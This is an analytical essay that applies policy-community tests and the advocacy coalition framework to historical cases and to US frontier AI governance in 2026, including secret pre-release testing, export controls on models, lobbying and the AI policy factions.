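*Model or Metaphor?* (Dowding 1995) reproduces a table in which David Marsh and R. A. W. Rhodes contrast policy communities with issue networks. The tests below adapt the table's entries on membership and shared values and add questions about venues, access and the movement of people and money.

| Question | Records to use | Sign of closure |
|---|---|---|
| How few and how stable are the participants? | Witness lists, lobbying reports | The same short list of organizations year after year |
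| Do they agree on the basics? | Testimony, written comments | Disputes about details but none about aims |
| Does one venue decide? | Statutes, committee assignments, court rulings | Every complaint ends up with the same body |
| Can outsiders see decisions and object in time? | Meeting logs, comment dockets | Officials settle the terms before outsiders hear of them |
| Do people and money circulate inside the group? | Career histories, lobbying reports, funding records | Staff and funds move among the same few organizations |

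Nobody has established cut-off scores for these questions, so the answers mean most in comparison with another policy area or an earlier decade.

**Participants.** Suppose 20 organizations testified in one five-year period and 16 of them testified again in the next. The retention rate is 80%, which looks closed. But if 80 organizations testified in the second period, the veterans made up only a fifth of them, so the test needs both figures. It also needs some measure of variety, since 20 trade associations from one industry differ from 20 assorted groups. LaPira and colleagues used normalized entropy, which can be written as

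***H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ* ÷ ln *k*,**

where *pᵢ* is the share of clients from industry *i* and *k* is the number of industries. With four industries, equal shares give a score of 1, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 0.12. In their data the beverage industry scored 0.34 and the environment 0.81.

Witness lists can mislead because committee staff choose the witnesses and may invite a critic for show. Lobbying reports miss anyone who spends less than a fifth of their time lobbying, and lobbyists decide for themselves which issue areas to report. A list may also be short because few other people care about the issue.

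A gap between what participants dispute and what informed outsiders dispute is a better sign of a closed policy community than agreement among participants. Comparing testimony with the publications of critics who never testify can reveal this gap. Participants may agree because the evidence is good, and a narrow debate is normal in Washington. *Structure of Policy Conflict* (2006) draws on interviews with 315 advocates and officials about 98 randomly chosen federal issues. Everyone involved understood that each issue had several dimensions, yet the number of distinct perspectives in the debate was surprisingly small.

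**Venue.** A community is unusually easy to identify as closed when one body has exclusive jurisdiction, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had over nuclear matters. Usually several bodies have authority on paper, and the test is whether any of them has overruled the main one in recent years. Even if none has, their deference can end suddenly. Dowding recounts how doctors had long dominated British health policy as a closed community, until Margaret Thatcher's government bypassed them by reviewing the National Health Service with a small team of ministers and hardly consulting them.

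**Access.** American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it. When outsiders get access matters more than how many comments they send. If an agency's meeting log shows a year of talks with companies before the proposal appeared, outsiders may be commenting on a settled bargain. These logs can omit telephone calls and private dinners. Even a million copies of one form letter may have changed nothing, so the test should compare the proposed rule with the final one and trace who asked for each change. A hearing can also admit outsiders but exclude their objections, as happened in nuclear licensing hearings when the boards ruled objections about emergency safety out of order.

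**Circulation.** Data on lobbyists' careers are plentiful. *The Structure of Washington Lobbying Networks* (Baumgartner, La Pira and Thomas 2008) used the employment histories of 1,717 registered lobbyists to trace their ties to former federal employers. But a revolving door between government and lobbying is a poor sign of closure by itself. LaPira and colleagues found that former officials were slightly more common in the crowded core (10.6% of lobbyists in the average issue area) than on the periphery (9.3%). They suggest that clients in crowded areas pay for lobbyists whose calls officials will return. A better sign of closure is one-sided movement, in which regulators come from the industry and return to it while critics never get such jobs. Money is as ambiguous a sign as the revolving door. *Does Money Buy Power* (Berry, Hojnacki and Kimball 2007) notes that earlier research had reached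 no settled conclusion about whether resources lead to influence.

The access test deserves the most weight. If outsiders can learn of a decision, object before it is final and sometimes change it, the community is open even if it is small and like-minded. Circulation deserves the least weight, because it is at most a cause of closure. Dowding observes that calling a community closed describes it without explaining it, so a challenger who concludes that a community is closed still has to find out whether money, law, expertise or habit keeps other people out.

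### Capture, technicality and secrecy

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads a regulator to serve that industry at the expense of the public it should protect. It differs from closure, which concerns who takes part in decisions. McFarland (1987), in *Interest Groups and Theories of Power in America*, contrasts two views of how common capture is. Theodore Lowi and others thought special interests had captured one policy system after another. James Q. Wilson thought that organized producers normally face organized opponents and that agencies act with some independence.

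A policy community can be closed without industry capture, and capture can persist when participation is broad. The Atomic Energy Commission ran a closed system, but the law told it to promote reactors, so its support for the industry does not prove capture. In state tobacco policy, the industry kept its influence even though many health advocates took part. Proving capture requires evidence that an agency departed from its legal duty or its own staff's findings because of the industry's influence. The difference matters for strategy because adding participants may do little to change a captured agency.

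Technical subjects also look closed to people who cannot follow them. Dowding discusses Caroline Cunningham's study of sea defenses on a peninsula in southeast England, where the debate was about engineering. Members of the local drainage committee, who had all suffered in the 1953 floods, wanted the most comprehensive protection. The ministry preferred something cheaper. Both sides had engineers, so expertise did little to settle the dispute. The ministry refused grants for schemes it disliked, while the committee asserted its legal right to go ahead with its own, though it had to find much of the money itself. Any resident could understand the underlying choice, which was whether a wall should withstand a once-in-a-century flood or a once-in-a-millennium one. A technical field is closed only if outsiders who hire or become experts still cannot get a hearing.

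A regulator has good reason to withhold a reactor's security plan or a company's trade secrets. Legitimate secrecy of this kind covers specific information, is meant to prevent a harm that officials can name, and allows someone independent to check their claim. Secrecy helps close a policy community when officials also withhold the reasons for a decision, or the fact that they are making one.

### Open debate, closed decision

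The federal budget is among the most open subjects in Washington. It was in the lobbying core in every year that LaPira and colleagues studied, and people argue about it constantly in public. Yet Birnbaum's review of *The Hollow Core* recounts that in 1990 a large group of top officials shut themselves away in a converted bar at the Officers Club of Andrews Air Force Base to negotiate, in complete secrecy, the details of what became that year's deficit reduction act. One lobbyist, Frederick Graefe, a former marine with a friend who was an officer at the base, managed to break their isolation.

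Under the five tests, the public debate would have looked open, with many participants, sharp disagreement and several competing committees. But the talks at Andrews had a fixed guest list, and outsiders had no way to object until the bargaining was over. The negotiators had a defense for this, since politicians may offer painful concessions only if their supporters cannot watch each offer. The closure was also incomplete, because members who had been absent from the talks could still reject the terms, and the House voted down the first version of the deal that October. Analysts therefore need to apply the tests twice, once to the public debate and once to the talks that settle the terms.

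## Whether a closed community governs frontier AI

The United States makes policy on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, in three arenas with different rules. Officials and a few companies settle how the government examines new models before release. Members of Congress write legislation. Engineers, most of them at the companies that build the models (labs), develop technical standards for measuring what a model can do and deciding whether it is safe enough. Many of the same people take part in all three, but a closed community in one arena is only weak evidence that the others are closed, so the five tests have to be applied to each separately.

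### How voluntary testing became hard to refuse

Government testing of AI models began by agreement. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading labs later did the same. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and the White House began work on an executive order. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration pulled one version when technology leaders were already at the White House for the signing. A leaked text of that version gave the government 90 days of access to a model, while the order President Trump signed on June 2 gave it up to 30.

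Under the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials build a classified process for measuring models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its unreleased model is covered, give the government access before any other "trusted partner" gets it, and help to choose those partners. One clause states that none of this should be read as a mandatory license. But Reddy points out in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that because the threshold is secret, a lab cannot check its own model against it and has to ask whether the model is covered.

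Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict what foreigners can obtain from American companies, to Mythos and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone until July 1. The department apparently acted because of a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that the export rules were poorly suited to the case. In May 2025, the administration had rescinded the rule that would have covered model weights, the numbers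 that make up a trained model.

Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the big question after June 12 was whether the government had singled out Anthropic. It had not, since it also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which went to only a small group of partners on June 26. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

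Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that several steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. He thinks OpenAI agreed to wait because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, which is a reasonable guess about motive but comes from a liberal think tank opposed to the administration. Better evidence came in October, when the government listed 28 messages it had sent to labs between June 25 and September 17. The messages identified the partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model, so approval had become routine by then.

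### Participants and their disagreements

Pre-release testing involves few participants. The order assigns the framework to six federal offices and gives only one group of outsiders, AI developers, a role in its design. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The arrangement is too new for anyone to calculate a retention rate and judge how stable its membership is.

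Far more organizations lobby Congress. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles federal disclosures, counted 648 companies that lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. The labs' spending grew much faster. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and slightly more than $3 million in the same years. Meta, which also builds frontier models but has many other interests in Washington, reported about $26 million in 2025. All of this is corporate money, so it shows that there are many participants but not that they are varied. But unions, child-safety groups and state officials have also fought over AI bills, and they have little in common with the labs or with each other.

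Standards work involves a smaller and more specialized group of labs, university researchers, CAISI and independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do. Anyone can publish a better test, but using it on a model before release requires the developer's permission.

The labs disagree publicly about who should regulate AI and how much. Anthropic supported California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which trade groups for other technology companies opposed. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the industry had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and was now reeling, and that some in the industry wanted to return to the kind of regulation in place under President Biden.

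The disputes within the pre-release testing framework are narrower than those outside it. The order concerns when the government sees a model and who else may use it early. Some of the industry's critics think companies should not build certain models, or should have to prove them safe before training them. Neither idea has a place in the framework, but both come up in Congress. Judged by what participants may argue about, then, pre-release testing looks closed and legislation does not.

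### Who can overrule the main decision-maker

The NSA's director decides on coverage after consulting other officials. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so neither a lab nor a member of the public can use it to appeal. Because the Commerce Department acted separately in June, at least two parts of the executive branch can hold up a model, but both answer to the president.

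Judges could still step in. An analysis at Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully impose licenses without a statute authorizing them, that the order cites none, and that courts would immediately block any attempt. The argument is persuasive on the law, but courts can act only if someone sues. A lab whose next release depends on officials' goodwill has good reason to wait a few weeks instead, even if it expects to win. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it is already fighting the Defense Department in federal court over an attempt to designate it a "supply chain risk".

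Atomic energy policy in the 1950s was harder for outsiders to reach than AI policy is now. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had exclusive jurisdiction, while any of several committees can hold a hearing on AI, and several senators have written to the administration asking about the framework. No single body controls AI legislation, and members of Congress have proposed competing bills. Nobody has final authority over AI standards. CAISI can recommend a testing method but cannot make a lab adopt it, so an outsider with a complaint may have nobody to take it to.

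### What outsiders can see, and when

Access is the most important of the five tests, and the framework fails it badly. The White House announced in August that it had finished the framework and would not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested the text, the participating companies and the legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act. The group sued on September 1. Its main reason, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, was that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release products. The government quickly produced 132 pages that disclosed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

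In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce the key documents anyway. Its letter of October 30 came with an index of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes:

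| Withheld | Pages | Main grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order of May 24, cited for the legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation, legal advice |
| 28 messages to labs naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, confidential business information |

The first message naming partners went out on June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were already deciding who could use new models while they were still writing the rules for those decisions. The government also said it had drawn the partners from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. The labs therefore supplied the names and officials cleared them, and a hospital or small software company that wasn't already a lab's customer had no obvious way to get on the list.

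Some of this secrecy is legitimate because it prevents specific harms. Publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train for it, and a public list of firms with early access would give foreign spies a list of targets. The case for withholding the procedure and the legal authority is much weaker, since the NSA could explain how it reaches a decision without revealing the threshold. Constantin reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. In October the government withheld the framework, partly under the FOIA exemption for classified information. The seven pages may quote the thresholds, or officials may have classified the pages later. A judge could read them and decide whether the exemption applies, but Bot Mutiny has found no ruling yet.

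*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still do not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether labs can still share models with foreign governments. Some of those outsiders are the labs' competitors, and a new company that wanted to build a frontier model could not learn the rules from any public document.

Access to legislation is much better, although in one case it came late. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, and Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws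 was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Interest groups of all kinds give draft bills to members of Congress, so a private draft is weak evidence of a closed community. Critics of this draft got it changed within days, before anyone had voted on it. But they had that chance only because the draft leaked. If it had stayed confidential until a friendly member introduced it, they could still have objected, but the bill would already have had sponsors.

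### What public comments show

Federal agencies also invite written comments on proposed rules and requests for information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected the comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from ten agencies. They included only cases in which the agency later responded, for example with guidance or a report. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments after removing those under two pages, near-identical mass mailings and files without usable text. They then used language models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

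The study looked for information capture, in which companies gain control of a regulator by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match. The results point the other way. Businesses submitted the most comments, 709, but universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. When businesses cited their own work, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities, though the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory.

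This is good evidence that outsiders put serious arguments on the record, but much weaker evidence that anyone acted on them. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also cite work by Yackee and others that found businesses disproportionately influential over final rules. A company that can call an official has less need to cite sources in a public comment, so industry could have a great deal of private influence even if its comments are thin.

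The sample is limited as evidence about closure because it excludes comments under two pages, which made up about three-quarters of the total and included 8,327 from individuals. Excluding them makes sense in a study of evidence, but the remaining commenters are mostly organizations with staff. The proposals also came from many agencies and covered AI in general, while the framework for frontier models never went out for comment.

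### Where the people and the expertise come from

Staff often move between the labs, the government and the think tanks. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who worries about AI takeover, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser since 2025, came from Scale AI, which supplies training data to labs. The two administrations brought in people with quite different views. Hiring from only one side would have suggested a closed community.

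Dean Ball's case illustrates how small the circle is. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thanks dozens of people, including a co-founder of Anthropic, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and an advocate at Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. He went to work in the White House that spring and returned to a think tank a few months later. People in this circle argue with counterparts at other companies and still read each other's drafts. John Heinz and his colleagues found much less contact between opposing lobbyists in the 1980s, although a page of acknowledgments is weaker evidence than a survey.

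Technical knowledge is a more serious barrier than personal connections. Ball lists seven tasks that a system for governing frontier AI should encourage, such as checking training data for security flaws, defending models against jailbreaks and watching for illicit requests. He says that only the developer could take primary responsibility for any of them. He seems right that developers must do the work, but they need not set the standards for it, just as airlines maintain their planes but do not write the safety rules for maintenance.

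Ball's own plan would separate the two roles. Government would authorize private bodies to certify labs that opted in, and those labs would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The private bodies would be new participants in setting standards, but they would depend on labs choosing to sign up, so Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

According to Tran and colleagues, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) shows how companies can use technical arguments about safety to steer regulators toward voluntary standards that suit the industry. This could happen when a regulator without its own test adopts one a lab has already published, making the lab's definition of the problem the official one. But the regulator would do the same if the lab had simply published the best test available. Proving that labs steer regulators on purpose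 would take a case in which officials dropped a stricter method they could have used.

### Two accusations about who is in charge

Critics on opposite sides say that a small circle controls AI policy, but they blame different groups. One side blames the industry. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts feared above all that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals over others. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy in 13, and the capture of academic research through funding and similar ties in ten.

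These interviews are a valuable record of what informed people believed when hardly any federal rules for frontier AI existed, but they do not measure influence, and 17 people is a small sample. Dickinson (2026) argues more generally in *Law Proofing the Future* that rules written for one technology spread their costs thinly across the public, while the benefits go to a few large companies, which have a strong incentive to shape the details. He concludes that legislators should mostly leave new technology to general law, such as the law of negligence. Large companies also have good lawyers, however, so this remedy may only move the contest to the courts.

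The events of June 2026 weaken the accusation that the industry controls AI policy. An industry with that control would not have let the government withdraw one leading lab's best models and delay another's. Labs may still gain something from the new arrangement, since three of them saw a draft of rules that their future competitors cannot read. But they are negotiating from a weak position, so they seem unlikely to have designed the arrangement.

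The other accusation is against philanthropists who worry about catastrophic risk from AI. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics said the network was steering Washington toward speculative dangers and toward licensing rules that would protect established labs, some of which had ties to the funder. Horizon denied that it existed to promote particular policies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, made a related charge, accusing Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the California law the company had backed spared start-ups by exempting companies with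 under $500 million in annual revenue.

Some of the concern is fair. A fellow helps decide which memo a senator reads, and the senator's constituents do not know who pays the fellow's salary. But Congress has very few technical staff, and without fellows its members would have to depend more on lobbyists. More than one side funds fellows. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific society. Such funding is evidence of access. To show control, a critic would need examples of offices that changed their position because of a fellow, and the reports mostly describe which offices the fellows worked in.

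Anthropic is the lab closest to the safety-minded funders, yet it has had the worst year of any lab in its dealings with Washington. That also counts against the idea that those funders run the circle. The June order gave people who worry about risk some of what they wanted, and it went against those in the administration who opposed new controls. But the officials who gained the most power from it work in national security, and neither accusation has much to do with them. The nearest precedent may be the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran a closed system for its own reasons while the companies adapted to it.

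### How Europe drafted its code

The European Union had a similar task in producing a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with its AI Act. Independent experts chaired the drafting, about a thousand people and organizations took part, and the chairs published three drafts before the final version in July 2025. Outsiders could therefore see each proposal and object while it could still be changed.

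Participants did not all have an equal say. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the companies building the models had their own workshops with the chairs, while many other participants were limited to written comments and online polls. Meta still disliked the outcome enough to refuse to sign. Like the American framework, the European code covers risks from cyberattacks, which weakens the argument that the subject is too sensitive for public rules. The American framework involves classified tests, which justify some difference in openness, but probably don't justify publishing no drafts when the European code had three.

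### Findings for each arena

Pre-release testing is closed. It has few participants and one main decision-maker, and outsiders learn of decisions after the fact, if at all. The state runs it, and the labs are junior partners who can complain but cannot easily refuse. This is therefore not industry capture, and a campaign against the labs would target the wrong people. The arrangement is also less secure than the old nuclear monopoly was, because it rests on an executive order and disputed uses of export law. A court ruling, a statute or a new president could end it quickly. The liberal Center for American Progress and the free-market James Madison Institute both warn that a president could use control over releases for political ends, so people with little else in common already have a reason to object.

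**Federal legislation is open but unequal.** Many groups take part, the labs fight among themselves, and critics can change a draft before a vote. Companies have more money and earlier access to lawmakers than most of their opponents. People who keep losing in Congress should first consider those advantages, or how few voters care about the issue, before concluding that they are excluded.

**Technical standards are partly closed**, and a lack of expertise keeps more people out than any rule does. The community is not fully closed, since a capable outsider can publish a test and a lab may adopt it. But only the developers can grant early access to their models, and no agency can make them use a stricter test than their own. This arena fits Hugh Heclo's description of issue networks well, because specialists can argue freely in it while the people their decisions affect are mostly absent.

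## Mapping the sides: the advocacy coalition framework

A challenger facing a closed policy community also needs to know who would take which side if the conflict grew. The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to explain long disputes over goals and technical facts. It has become the main rival to Baumgartner and Jones's account of how subsystems change.

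An advocacy coalition is a set of people from different organizations who share policy beliefs and coordinate over years. Legislators, agency officials, lobbyists, researchers, journalists and even judges can belong to one. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at an Atomic Energy Commission laboratory but belonged with the residents fighting the commission's reactors, so a map that showed only organizations would have put them on the wrong side.

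### Three levels of belief

Sabatier and Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, sort beliefs by how general they are. Deep core beliefs concern human nature, the ranking of values such as liberty and equality, and the proper roles of government and markets. People acquire most of them in childhood and rarely change them. Policy core beliefs apply to a whole subsystem and cover questions such as whose welfare counts, how serious the problem is and what causes it. They are also very hard to change. Secondary beliefs concern narrower matters, such as the rules of one program or the causes of a problem in one place, and people change them most easily.

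People disagreed for decades about whether to develop or preserve the land around Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border. This is a policy core dispute. Both sides might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion is severe, because that is a secondary matter.

People who share deep core beliefs can still disagree about a particular policy. Some conservatives who generally prefer markets support strong regulation of water pollution because they think markets fail there. The framework therefore predicts that coalitions will form around policy core beliefs. A subsystem usually has two to five coalitions, one of them dominant, and they tend to last a decade or more. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) advise researchers to study a period of at least ten years, partly because it takes that long to see how a policy turned out and whether anyone learned from it.

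Fear helps hold coalitions together. People remember defeats better than victories, and they come to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they really are. Sabatier and his colleagues called this exaggeration the devil shift. It makes allies seem more valuable and compromise more dangerous. Policy brokers try to limit the conflict and find terms that both sides can accept.

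There is some evidence that beliefs organize these alliances. Weible asked people involved in a dispute over marine protected areas in California whom they tried to coordinate with, and their answers fell into clusters that matched their policy core beliefs. But commercial and recreational fishers, who both opposed the protected areas, disagreed about what was causing the problem and coordinated separately.

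Edella Schlager objected that shared beliefs do not explain why anyone does the work of coordinating when they could leave it to their allies. Sabatier and Weible replied that cooperation takes little effort among people who trust each other, that the devil shift exaggerates the benefits of cooperating, and that cooperation may require little more than watching what allies do and acting accordingly. They conceded that nobody had yet tested these explanations.

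### Four routes to major change

In this framework, a policy change is major if it alters the policy core of a program and minor if it alters only secondary features. The original version had two sources of change, outside shocks and learning. Sabatier and Weible added shocks within the subsystem and negotiated agreements.

**Outside shocks** include recessions, changes of government and decisions in other subsystems. The 1979 Iranian revolution affected American policy on car pollution through an oil embargo and the election of Ronald Reagan. Such shocks can give a minority coalition more money, public support or allies in office, and may allow it to replace the dominant one.

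**Shocks within the subsystem** are failures of the policy itself, such as the 1969 oil spill off Santa Barbara, California. They can redistribute resources too, but they also confirm what the dominant coalition's critics have been saying and make the coalition doubt its own beliefs.

**Learning** means lasting changes in what people think or intend as a result of experience or new information. It can take ten years or more and mostly affects secondary beliefs, because people tend to filter out evidence against their policy core beliefs.

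**Negotiated agreement** becomes possible after a damaging stalemate, when every side finds the status quo unacceptable. Sabatier and Weible recommend including every important group, giving each a veto, appointing a neutral chair, and allowing at least six meetings over about a year. Much of the dispute must be about facts, since people are unlikely to negotiate away their moral convictions. The parties must also have few attractive alternatives, because a side that expects to win in court has little reason to compromise.

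### Two theories and two nuclear accidents

The two theories imply different things about what happens after a reactor accident:

| Question | Punctuated equilibrium | Advocacy coalition framework |
|---|---|---|
| What moves first? | Attention and the policy image | The coalitions' relative resources, or the dominant coalition's confidence |
| Does change need wide attention? | Yes | Not always, since coalitions can learn or negotiate without it |
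| Who are the newcomers? | People and institutions with little earlier part in the issue | Often a minority coalition that has wanted the change for years |
| What would count against the theory? | A large change with no earlier rise in attention or change of venue | A major change by none of the recognized routes, or coalitions that regroup after every event |

Sweden makes a good test because two foreign accidents affected the same subsystem within seven years. The Social Democrats, then the main opposition party, had supported nuclear power. About a week after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, and less than six months before a general election, they backed a referendum. Swedes voted in March 1980 on three options, all of which would eventually end nuclear power in the country. Parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor, but it let the industry finish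 and run all twelve reactors in its program.

Chernobyl, in April 1986, was a far worse accident, and its fallout reached Sweden. The Social Democrats were in government by then. In 1988 parliament decided to close two reactors in the mid-1990s, but a three-party deal removed that deadline in 1991, and the first reactor did not close until 1999.

The Swedish political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt used both accidents to test the framework, through case studies of how politicians reached their decisions. Such studies can uncover motives that a before-and-after comparison would miss. According to Sabatier and Weible, his 2005 study found that actors traded some of their policy core beliefs for short-term interests in party unity and votes.

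That result fits poorly with the advocacy coalition framework, in which people enter politics to turn their beliefs into policy. An outside shock came before the change, as the framework requires, but the party did not need to learn anything about reactors to see the electoral danger. Punctuated equilibrium explains the referendum somewhat better, since attention jumped and the decision moved to a venue with millions of new participants. But politicians already involved in the issue invited those participants in.

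Chernobyl was a worse accident than the one in 1979, but it did not bring a larger or more lasting change. The most likely explanation is political timing. In 1979 the largest party was divided and facing an election within months, while in 1986 it was in office, the next election was more than two years away and a closing date already existed. Either theory can explain this outcome in hindsight, but neither would have predicted it from the size of the accident. Two episodes in one country are also too few to decide between the theories.

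### How often each route appears

Pierce, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *There and Back Again*, catalogued 161 applications of the framework from 2007 to 2014, twice as many as an earlier review had covered for the previous two decades. A later review examined the 67 articles from those years that dealt with policy change. Knowt's *Policy Change*, a set of study notes on that review, reports that the articles described 148 policy processes, of which 131 ended in change. Researchers identified these routes among the 131:

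| Route | Cases | Share | Only route identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock | 78 | 60% | 20 |
| Learning | 73 | 56% | 16 |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 | 31% | 13 |
| Imposed by a higher level of government | 20 | 15% | 2 |
| Shock within the subsystem | 13 | 10% | 1 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 71 cases involved more than one route. Change imposed from above is a fifth route, which the framework's developers treat separately because it comes from outside the contest between coalitions.

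According to the notes, the evidence supports the idea that outside shocks go with major change, since shocks appear in 64% of the changes that researchers called major. But they also appear in 60% of all changes, a difference of only four percentage points. The difference for learning is just as small, at 60% of minor changes and 56% of all changes. The results on negotiation are worse for the framework, which treats a damaging stalemate as the basic precondition for agreement. Researchers reported such a stalemate in only 12 of the 41 negotiated cases, and a policy broker also in 12.

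In eight cases, researchers identified no route. These would be counterexamples to the claim that at least one route is necessary, unless the researchers did not look for one. The review also assumed heightened attention in every policy change, so it cannot show whether attention is necessary, which is one of the main points on which the two theories differ.

Only 17 of the 148 processes ended without change. Researchers write few case studies of shocks that change nothing, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often shocks fail. That gap matters because critics say a shock explains little until someone exploits it. Sabatier and Weible accept much of this criticism. They call a shock necessary but not sufficient and say skillful leaders are needed to turn an opening into a new policy.

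The review's figures suggest that organized effort matters with or without an outside shock. A minority coalition mobilized in 81 of the 131 changes, more than the number that involved any single route. These included 44 of the 78 changes with an outside shock (56%) and 37 of the other 53 (70%). But without more cases of failed mobilization, nobody can tell how much the effort improved the odds of change.

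In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Dowding argues that the framework mostly describes how people form beliefs and bring them into politics, and that most of its hypotheses are relatively trivial and have little empirical confirmation. The review gives his argument considerable support. Researchers still use and revise the framework, as shown by the eleven case studies in Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025), *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*. A map of beliefs can still help a challenger see which alliances are fragile, even if it cannot predict when a policy will change.

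### Six factions in AI politics

The argument over AI has many sides, as McQue (2026) explains in *The AI safety debate is confusing*. In *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) names six: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The institute helps progressive organizations use new technology, so the guide surveys the field from the left and may draw finer distinctions among progressives than a conservative guide would.

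Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes four of the same groups, leaving out the AI Populists and the Pragmatists. He discloses that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the largest funder on the safety side. The two guides agree on the main divisions, but neither was written by a supporter of the Tech Right.

The table sorts five of the factions' positions by level of belief. It is an interpretation of what their leading members say and campaign for, and a proper study would survey them or code their documents.

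| Faction | Deep core | Policy core | Secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Faith in technology and free markets | Regulation protects established companies and helps China | One federal law instead of state laws; freer chip exports |
| AI Safety | Concern for humanity's survival; generally favorable to technology | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so labs need binding rules | Model evaluations; strict limits on chip exports |
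| AI Ethics | Equality and fair treatment | Present harms, such as biased systems, deserve priority | Published descriptions of models, called model cards |
| AI Populists | Opposition to concentrated wealth and power | The problem is who controls AI | A halt to new data centers; a "token tax"; antitrust action |
| MAGA Populists | Family, religion and distrust of elites | Big Tech threatens workers, children and communities | Limits on minors' use of chatbots and on data centers |

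The Pragmatists are hard to assign to a coalition. According to Gage's guide, they shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns, so they may be policy brokers, but people who draft bills usually have preferences of their own.

Safety advocates and the Tech Right have similar deep core beliefs, but this has not made them allies. Leicht writes in *the devil you know* that safety advocates are perhaps the most pro-technology of the Tech Right's opponents, yet the Tech Right attacks them more than it attacks populists who are much more hostile to technology. The framework would explain this by their disagreement at the policy core, where safety advocates see a possible catastrophe and the Tech Right sees an excuse for regulation. Leicht also blames quarrels within Silicon Valley and the safety movement's mistakes.

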